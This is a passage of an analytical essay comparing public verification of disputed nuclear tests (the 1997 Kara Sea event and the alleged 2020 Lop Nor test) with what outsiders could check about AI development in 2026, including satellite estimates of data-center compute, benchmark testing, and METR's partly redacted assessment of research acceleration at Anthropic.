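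A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that the event was natural and had happened under the Kara Sea. He was right about the location, but he put the event's magnitude at only 1 or 2.

The data center, then a prototype in Virginia, had located the event automatically within about an hour. Its analysts later put it in almost the same spot, at sea and more than 100 km southeast of the test site. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, point out that the whole margin of error was also at sea, whichever model of the Earth's structure the analysts used. The sea there is about 400 m deep. Russia would have needed a huge drilling operation to test a bomb under the seabed, and a bomb in the water would have made a loud underwater sound.

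Alewine's office had this information a week before the newspaper story. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, the director of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, sent him a long fax, including seismograms, that placed the event offshore and at least 100 km from the test site.

#### What the open station in Finland showed

The nearest IMS station, an array in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge. But KEVO, a nearby station in Finland, was running. Its records were open because it belonged to the Global Seismographic Network, and they included Soviet nuclear tests on Novaya Zemlya. So seismologists could compare the new event with known explosions recorded by the same instrument.

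One comparison needed only a clock, because the gap between the arrivals of the P-waves and the slower S-waves grows with distance. The gap at KEVO was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 event than for a nuclear test in October 1990. The test had been 1,048 km from the station, and the data center's location put the new event 1,127 km away, or 79 km further. At typical speeds for this distance of 8 km a second for P-waves and 4.5 km a second for S-waves, the extra delay should be

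79 ÷ 4.5 − 79 ÷ 8 = 17.6 − 9.9 = 7.7 seconds.

The measured delay was therefore about right for the offshore location but wrong for the test site, and Richards and Kim considered this alone clear evidence that the event had not happened at the site.

The other comparison used the relative strength of the P-waves and S-waves. Explosions produce mostly P-waves, while earthquakes also produce strong S-waves. Seismologists had found that for small events this difference is clearest at high frequencies, if a station is close enough to record them. At KEVO, the ratio of S-wave to P-wave strength was much higher for the 1997 event than for three nuclear tests. British seismologists found the same at KEVO and at a second Finnish station.

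An aftershock also followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but a small explosion on Novaya Zemlya would not have produced one large enough to detect.

Some of the evidence officials gave to the press was mistaken. One report treated the event's listed depth of zero as a sign that it was not an earthquake, but analysts had fixed the depth at zero because they had no nearby stations from which to calculate it. Alewine spoke of "explosive characteristics", and the newspaper explained that the waves had started very sharply. Earthquake waves can also start sharply at stations in certain directions from the source.

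The reported size was also too large. The bulletin's magnitude of 3.9 was an average from two stations. Stations in Scandinavia record unusually strong waves from this region, for much the same reason that Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had looked too large. Only the most sensitive stations detect a small event, so its average magnitude tends to come from stations that give high readings. Sykes compared the event with a 1986 earthquake in nearly the same place, which had a corrected magnitude of 4.26. The 1997 waves were about a tenth as large, which gave a magnitude of 3.25. A nuclear explosion of that magnitude on Novaya Zemlya would have yielded about 50 tons.

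#### How the government changed its position

According to Nilsen (1997), the Air Force center reached much the same conclusion in a classified study of 4 September, judging that the event was most likely a small earthquake about 130 km from the test site. But in late September other officials still called the event "unresolved". The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the head of the prototype data center to present the data at a research conference on 25 September.

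On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the panel ruled out a nuclear explosion but would not say for certain that the event was an earthquake. By then test-monitoring seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada largely agreed that it was. Such caution is hard to justify on the seismic evidence, but the panel had withdrawn the accusation of a nuclear test, which mattered more.

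Sykes thought that officials had leaked the story to make the treaty look impossible to verify just before the Senate considered it. He had campaigned for a test ban for decades, and the public evidence cannot show what the officials intended. But officials had made similar mistakes before. By his count, seismologists had found five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, and Defense Department officials had described four of them as suspicious or ambiguous.

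One of the five, on 31 December 1992, had a magnitude of only 2.7. ARPA hired several consulting firms to study it, probably at a cost of several million dollars. Ringdal compared it with tests that the array in northern Norway had recorded in 1988 and 1990, and showed that its S-waves were too strong for an explosion. Analysts could thus identify even a very small event when a sensitive station had recorded suitable explosions for comparison.

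### The accusation about Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations.

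The CTBTO replied the same day that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on that date. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. He said there was very little chance that it was anything but "a singular explosion".

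Later that day the CTBTO announced that its system had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. The system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organization mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the system could have recorded something too weak to resemble a test. Yeaw had also supplied the exact minute, which makes a faint signal much easier to find. But most readers of the first statement would have assumed that the system had recorded nothing.

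China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States may have had the motive China suggested, but that does not bear on what happened in 2020. China's denial is not evidence either, because China would have denied a real test too. Seismologists established from seismic waves that Russia's denial in 1997 was true.

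### What outsiders could look up

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington compared commercial satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 to look for signs of a test. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area, where China had reportedly carried out smaller underground tests before 1996. But they had only two images of one part of a large site, and a test in an existing tunnel might leave no visible sign from above.

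They also searched several public earthquake catalogs and found no event at Lop Nor that day. The nearest candidate was an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 about 200 km away. The absence of a smaller event from the catalogs is weak evidence that none occurred. Kitov estimates that even the IMS bulletin is complete for this region only above about magnitude 4.0, so it misses many events of magnitude 2.75.

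Anyone who wanted to find the signal needed the seismograms. The station that Yeaw described is at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (SWP, 2026), an analysis from a research institute in Berlin. The IMS has an array there. The Global Seismographic Network also has a station there, and anyone can download its records, though a single instrument is less suitable than an array for such a weak signal. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the readings behind the accusation as public. Yeaw would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

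By 19 February NORSAR had found a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nor. The signal had been in the archives for more than five and a half years, much as the Soviet test of October 1961 had gone unnoticed on film. Outsiders could check the claim within two days of learning the time of the alleged test, but nobody outside government seems to have noticed the event before then.

#### A search for smaller events

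Kitov tried a more sensitive method on IMS records. The standard detector compares the average strength of the signal over a short time with its average over a longer time, and reports a detection when the ratio rises past a set level. It ignores the shape of the wave. Kitov instead took recordings of known events as templates and looked for stretches of the record with the same shape. For a template x and a stretch of record y, a computer can measure the match as

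c = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²).

The value of c is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, even if one is a thousand times larger, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. An event's shape can therefore reveal it when its strength alone would not. Kitov puts the improvement at about a factor of ten.

Kitov searched three days, 21 to 23 June 2020, because the news reports he had seen gave no exact time. The method found 30 events in a region roughly 750 km across, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one event in the region that day, at 10:38 UTC, probably the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez had found. Of the 30 events, 20 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC. He took this as a sign that most were mine blasts and other industrial activity. The alleged test also falls within these hours.

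Kitov identified none of the events as a nuclear test, but his search could easily have missed one. A template works only for events close to the one that produced it, within several kilometers when the station is fairly near. His 76 templates left most of the region uncovered. They also appear to date from 2003 or later, so none would have come from a Chinese nuclear test, the last of which was in 1996. A computer produced the list of 30 events, and analysts had not checked it.

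The same method might do much better with records of past explosions as templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought such records could let the IMS detect new explosions at the same site down to a few tons or less. Detecting an event this way would not show that it was an explosion, since a small earthquake nearby can produce similar waves.

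### What a single station can show

NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place". The event's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as they would be from an explosion. But NORSAR had only one good recording, and it warned that an earthquake can look like this too.

An earthquake sends out strong P-waves in some directions and strong S-waves in others, so a single station can record strong P-waves and weak S-waves, as it would from an explosion. Stations on several sides would reveal the difference, because an explosion should look much the same from every direction. Strong S-waves at one station are therefore strong evidence against an explosion, but weak S-waves are much weaker evidence for one. The Geneva experts of 1958 faced the same imbalance with first motions.

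Outsiders can therefore often clear a country of a secret test with modest data, but they need much more to show that it conducted one. The table compares the data they had in the two cases.

| | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nor, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.25 to 3.9 | 2.75 |
| Good recordings | Several stations | One station |
| Location | At sea, well away from the test site | Uncertain |
| P-waves and S-waves | Like an earthquake | Like an explosion, from one direction |
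| Nuclear tests for comparison | Three on the same instrument | Much larger tests, the last in 1996 |
| Time from event to public accusation | 12 days | More than 5 years |

The location settled the Kara Sea case almost by itself, but it is the weakest part of the evidence at Lop Nor. The CTBTO's published coordinates are more than 100 km from the test site, according to Osugi, but they may be badly wrong. An array can estimate a signal's direction from the slightly different times at which it reaches each instrument, but an error of five degrees at 720 km moves the location by about 60 km. The time between the arrival of the P-waves and S-waves can give the distance, as it did at KEVO, but weak S-waves are hard to time.

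This also limits what anyone can say about the two events 12 seconds apart. SWP suggests that the first was a muffled nuclear explosion and the second was the collapse of its cavity. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that closely spaced earthquakes can also produce such a pair. The published coordinates place the events nearly 60 km apart, which would rule out a collapse caused by the first event if they were accurate, but the errors are probably large enough that this explanation remains possible. A collapse fits a little awkwardly with the claim of decoupling, because a cavity muffles an explosion best when its walls stay intact.

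Seismologists also had little to compare the event with. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten Chinese tests from 1990 to 1996. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times larger than those of the 2020 event. Large explosions produce relatively less high-frequency energy than small ones, so seismologists have to correct for size before comparing them. Larger events near Lop Nor are still fairly straightforward to identify. Dengler, a retired geology professor, used to ask students in an introductory course to tell an earthquake from an explosion on the final exam, and most could. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests.

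#### From a small signal to a claimed yield

Published estimates of the event's size vary considerably. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, first told NPR that an ordinary underground explosion of this magnitude might have a yield of tens of tons. NORSAR then gave a range of 3 to 15 metric tons, and SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department. If the magnitude comes from only one station, analysts cannot average out its tendency to read high or low.

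Decoupling would make the true yield larger than the seismic signal suggests. According to Liang, a 2012 National Academies study estimated that decoupling reduces the signal 20 to 40 times in hard rock, compared with 70 times in salt in Vela Uniform's Sterling test. An explosion of 200 to 400 tons in a hard-rock cavity could therefore produce the signal of a 10-ton explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nor's geology suits decoupling because the site is in a salt lake, but Liang says China's known tests there were in granite and other rock.

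SWP leans further toward the American claim than NORSAR does. It argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would suggest a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. The argument is partly circular, since SWP gets that yield by assuming that someone muffled the explosion. Without that assumption, the signal fits a chemical blast of about 10 tons or a very small earthquake. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive.

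Secret intelligence may strengthen the American case. The Polish institute PISM (2026) thinks officials had high confidence in their sources, because authorized members of Congress have not disputed the assessments. That is weak support, because the silence of people who cannot discuss classified material is hard to interpret. PISM also says officials could have mistaken a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment for a nuclear test. Radioactive material from the event could have settled the question, but nobody has announced finding any.

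If the CTBT were in force, the United States could ask for an inspection of the site. China would have to respond to formal questions, and it could reduce suspicion by giving notice of large chemical explosions. Without these procedures, the public evidence consists mainly of one station's records and a few satellite images.

### A new explosion with a known answer

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions. The crew added tracers, which presumably let scientists track how gas from an explosion escapes through the rock.

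The experiment should provide badly needed measurements of how much of a muffled explosion's energy becomes seismic waves and how those waves differ from an earthquake's. Most earlier evidence on this muffling, called decoupling, comes from a few old tests such as Sterling.

But an explosion in Nevada cannot show how waves travel from Lop Nor to Kazakhstan, and the dispute over Soviet yields had shown that Nevada data can mislead when applied elsewhere. In 1997 Sykes proposed that the United States, Russia and China each set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons at their test sites, with foreign observers present. A blast at Lop Nor would have given every station in the region a signal from a known location, which researchers lacked in 2026.

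The Energy Department says it will use the new data to improve American detection methods. Outsiders can use the data to judge the 2020 claim only if the department releases the records and the details of the explosion. Otherwise the experiment may widen the gap between what officials and their critics can test.

### The detention of Youlin Chen

In July 2026 Reuters revealed that China had been holding an American seismologist, Youlin Chen, since November 2024. Chen was born in China, became an American citizen in 2011 and lives in Boston. Landay (2026), in *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated him as wrongfully detained on 19 March 2026. Three senators had requested the designation in a December 2025 letter.

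Reuters reviewed a December 2020 paper by Chen about the size of North Korea's six known nuclear tests and how to distinguish their signals from those of earthquakes. According to its cover, he wrote it for the State Department's arms control bureau, and it was "approved for public release".

The public knows much less about the charges. Chen's supporters say the authorities charged him with espionage on 1 May 2025. CNN's *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) also attributes the spying charges to his supporters and an American lawmaker. The Chinese embassy did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and these reports include no Chinese statement of the evidence. Chen had not stood trial by mid-July.

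The rest of the account comes mainly from Chen's wife, Yufang Rong, also a seismologist, and from Eric Lebson, a former national security official who advises the family. They say state security officers arrested Chen at Beijing's airport after he visited relatives and lectured at two universities. Rong says that officials have interrogated him more than 100 times about his work on North Korean tests, that he has lost 30 to 40 pounds, and that he did not see a lawyer for more than 13 months. Lebson says Chen worked for a government contractor but never had a security clearance, and that he used public Chinese data and collaborated with Chinese academics.

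Lebson believes that China wants to use Chen's expertise to hide tests by decoupling. He has offered no direct evidence, and no public evidence connects the arrest with the dispute over Lop Nor, which began 15 months later. The State Department and the Air Force's research laboratory had paid for Chen's research, so Chinese investigators may have thought it was an intelligence project. American seismologists would consider such funding an ordinary grant, and in the 1980s the same kind of funding supported some of the American government's best-informed critics.

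If his supporters are right about the data, the case shows that using an open archive can still put a researcher at legal risk. Human rights groups say that Chinese law lets the authorities declare information secret after it has been public, so a researcher could break the law by using data that were open at the time. Someone in Norway or New York can still download seismograms without facing arrest. The danger is greatest for people with family in China, and for those who visit its universities and work with its seismologists. These people are also among the most likely to know about local mine blasts, small earthquakes and the region's rock, which outsiders need to understand before they can explain a weak signal from Lop Nor.

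## What outsiders can check about AI development in 2026

An underground explosion sends waves across borders, so a seismologist in Finland can study a Russian event without asking anyone in Russia. Training an AI model, the long computation in which the model learns from data, sends out no such signal, but it requires buildings full of specialized chips, and their cooling equipment is visible from above. Once a company sells access to the finished model, customers can test it. But the company's records of how fast its research is moving and what its unreleased models can do stay private unless it chooses to share them. How well outsiders can check a claim about AI therefore depends mostly on which of these kinds of evidence supports it.

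### Estimating compute from satellite images

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the computing capacity of the world's large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff find the sites mostly through company announcements, news reports and social media. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

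A warehouse can look much like a data center, so the staff look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. In the United States, diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity and sometimes includes a full site plan.

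The main calculation starts from heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

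where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 m across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which standard conversions turn into about 212 MW.

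The number of chips follows from

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment).

A photograph of a roof cannot show which chips are inside, so unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had recently acquired. It then converts the total to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

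Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to the Chinese company Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and compared it with Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data center. They put the Huawei campus's capacity at 286 MW, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the public database, gives 170 MW. The figures are compatible because the lower one leaves out empty racks and a building that is not yet running.

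| Step | Estimate for Horinger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four finished buildings | 286 MW | Cooling equipment in satellite images |
| Capacity allowing for empty racks | about 216 MW | Reported occupancy of about 76 percent in the area |
| Capacity in operation | 170 MW | Signs of activity at three of the buildings |
| Chips in operation | about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay |
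| Compute in operation | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about performance |
| Share of Colossus 2's compute | 7 percent | Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 |

The signs of activity were small. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. Cars were parked outside one building. The fourth building had shown no such signs, but it passed a completion step in September 2026, according to a local government notice, and Epoch expects it to be running by late December. The estimate leaves out the campus's northern zone, where the nearly identical buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips.

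#### How large the errors are

Cottier and Bye estimate the compute at Huawei's Horinger site at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has about 3 to 12 percent of its capacity. The exact share is uncertain, but Horinger is clearly far smaller.

Power estimates are more accurate than compute estimates because they do not require guessing the type of chip. Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had a reference figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so this is slightly weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a single estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of two.

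Systematic errors are the greater danger, as they were when American officials applied an equation from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. The staff noticed the error because no building of that size could use so much power. They might have missed a smaller mistake of the same kind. Most of the sites in the database are American, so the model has probably been tested less against Chinese equipment.

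Using several kinds of evidence helps limit the effect of any one error. For the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from reports of the site's power capacity and others from its cooling equipment or chips, so a single misread image could not have distorted them all.

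#### Who can repeat the calculation

Anyone can download Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) database as a CSV file, and reuse or republish the data with credit. When the project started, Epoch AI (2025) also released the satellite images it had commissioned. A skeptic can therefore recount the fans, assume a different chip and publish another answer without asking Epoch or Huawei, which is the nearest thing in AI to ordering a WWSSN film chip.

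Epoch's work has limits as a public resource. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis has a rival model that also uses satellite images, but the firm sells it to companies. Sharp new images cost money, so most people who check Epoch's work will see only images that Epoch chose to buy.

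Epoch also misses many sites. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Small data centers attract little attention, and Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside.

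Outsiders may know a data center's power to within 40 percent, but even a perfect estimate would not show who uses the building or for what. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from other companies, often under secret terms.

### Testing the models that companies release

Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests. Outside groups can run their own tests as soon as they can buy access. In November 2025, for instance, Epoch ran some of its benchmarks on new models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

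Different models have often taken different tests, so their scores are hard to compare directly. Epoch combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. *epoch ai*, a short online reference page, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

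score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit more capable should score about 73 percent. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Two models can then be compared even if they have no test in common, provided that enough other models connect their tests.

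Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, ranks models on its own index. The two groups use different tests, so their rankings can differ a little even when both have tested a model properly. If both place a model well below what its developer's scores suggested, the developer's choice of tests is a likely explanation.

Outside testers can also measure things that a developer has little reason to advertise. In its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model could not answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed instead of saying it did not know. It calls this share the hallucination rate. The rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on half of the other 40 would have a rate of 50 percent but only 20 wrong answers. Many models have an effort setting, which controls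 how much computation they use before they answer. This setting can affect the result, so a fair comparison has to report it, much as a seismologist had to know a station's magnification.

Developers keep some control over these tests because most of the leading models run only on computers they own or rent. If a developer changes or withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the old test. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download the file of numbers that makes up the model and test the same copy years later. Once the strongest closed models are changed or withdrawn, only their published scores remain, and these resemble the old printed station bulletins more than the films.

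#### What a released model cannot show

A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, two earlier models. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, roughly a month's progress. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built it for internal research without trying to improve its other skills. If so, even a good general benchmark would not have shown the ability that matters most for the speed of research.

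Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model before releasing it. Epoch tested Mythos Preview this way, as did METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a larger pilot study, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text those models write while reasoning through a problem. This access provided much better evidence than a released model can, but METR had it only because the four companies agreed.

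The difference matters for the most disputed question of late 2026, whether AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

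METR studied that question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

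Anthropic showed the team how it divided its compute among different kinds of training, how its internal models scored on benchmarks, and what it expected of a future model. The team also saw staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

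METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and may not hold for messier work. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would come from the measurements. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to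 benchmarks.

Outsiders can't easily find out which explanation is right. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, but its hundreds of benchmarks are mostly internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable. Someone with only the public data could calculate a trend for released models but couldn't reproduce the 1.9 figure.

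METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Satellite estimates do little to help check the statement about compute, because they rarely show how much of a rented data center Anthropic uses, let alone how much of that goes to training.

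#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report opens with such a statement. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

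The missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from accelerating further, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. METR reported no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. This may be its most important conclusion for anyone planning ahead, but readers have to take it largely on trust. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would be useful for a second group of experts to examine it.

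Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it trains its models would help competitors. But the redactions also make it harder to find any mistakes METR may have made. The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to supply the full report or the missing passages (White 2026). White accepted that this would make METR's findings difficult for outsiders to check, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

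Anthropic's endorsement adds little to what METR found, because it is hard to say which way the company's interests would bias it. Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports its case. Such evidence may also appeal to investors, but it could bring stricter regulation.

METR is in a similar position to the weapons-laboratory scientists who saw the secret data on Soviet tests in the 1980s. METR had better evidence than any outsider and was free to disagree with the people who supplied it. But its work only partly meets the standard for an independent check, because it needed Anthropic's permission to publish the details. It also depends on developers for future access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on trial risk assessments.

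METR also depended on what Anthropic's employees were willing to say. METR can tell its readers when Anthropic redacts a paragraph, but it may not know when an employee leaves something out of an interview. The internal data were often ambiguous, so a few cautious answers among about fifteen interviews could have significantly affected METR's conclusions.

### What the August risk report left out

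METR has used its freedom to criticize. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

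The August report raised a different problem, which METR could see by comparing the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added in the private text that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

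The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was below 2. American officials had made a similar mistake when they treated uncertain estimates near the 150 kt limit as evidence of which side a Soviet test fell on. They erred toward accusing the Soviet Union of violations, whereas Anthropic's wording made its own acceleration look smaller.

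Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone who had read only the public version in August would not have known how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

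## Could open AI monitoring create a similar community?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the WWSSN's open records and AI monitoring, so the one below is an inference from the two histories. Writers on AI verification mention Vela, but mainly as an example of government spending on engineering.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended in August 2026 that DARPA fund prototypes of AI verification tools, and cited Project Vela as the precedent. Vela began four years before the limited test ban of 1963, and Vela Uniform studied the underground tests that the treaty allowed, but the institute described Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, names Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspirations. Amodo's tools would let outsiders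 check a few narrow claims while developers withheld their models, their data and most details of their equipment. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress draws a parallel with the CTBT's seismic network, which sends its data to governments.

The proposal closest to an open archive is *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It suggests an "Open Compute Verification Observatory", to which publicly funded computing centers would send readings of their chips' power, temperature and clock speed, labeled with what the chips were doing. The inspiration was satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, official channels released almost no information. Within about two months, Bert Hubert and volunteers had built a network of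 receivers that publicly tracks the satellites' clocks and orbits. They could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal's format. The post acknowledges that a data center broadcasts no such signal, so its operator would have to choose to release the readings.

### What the main proposals would record, and for whom

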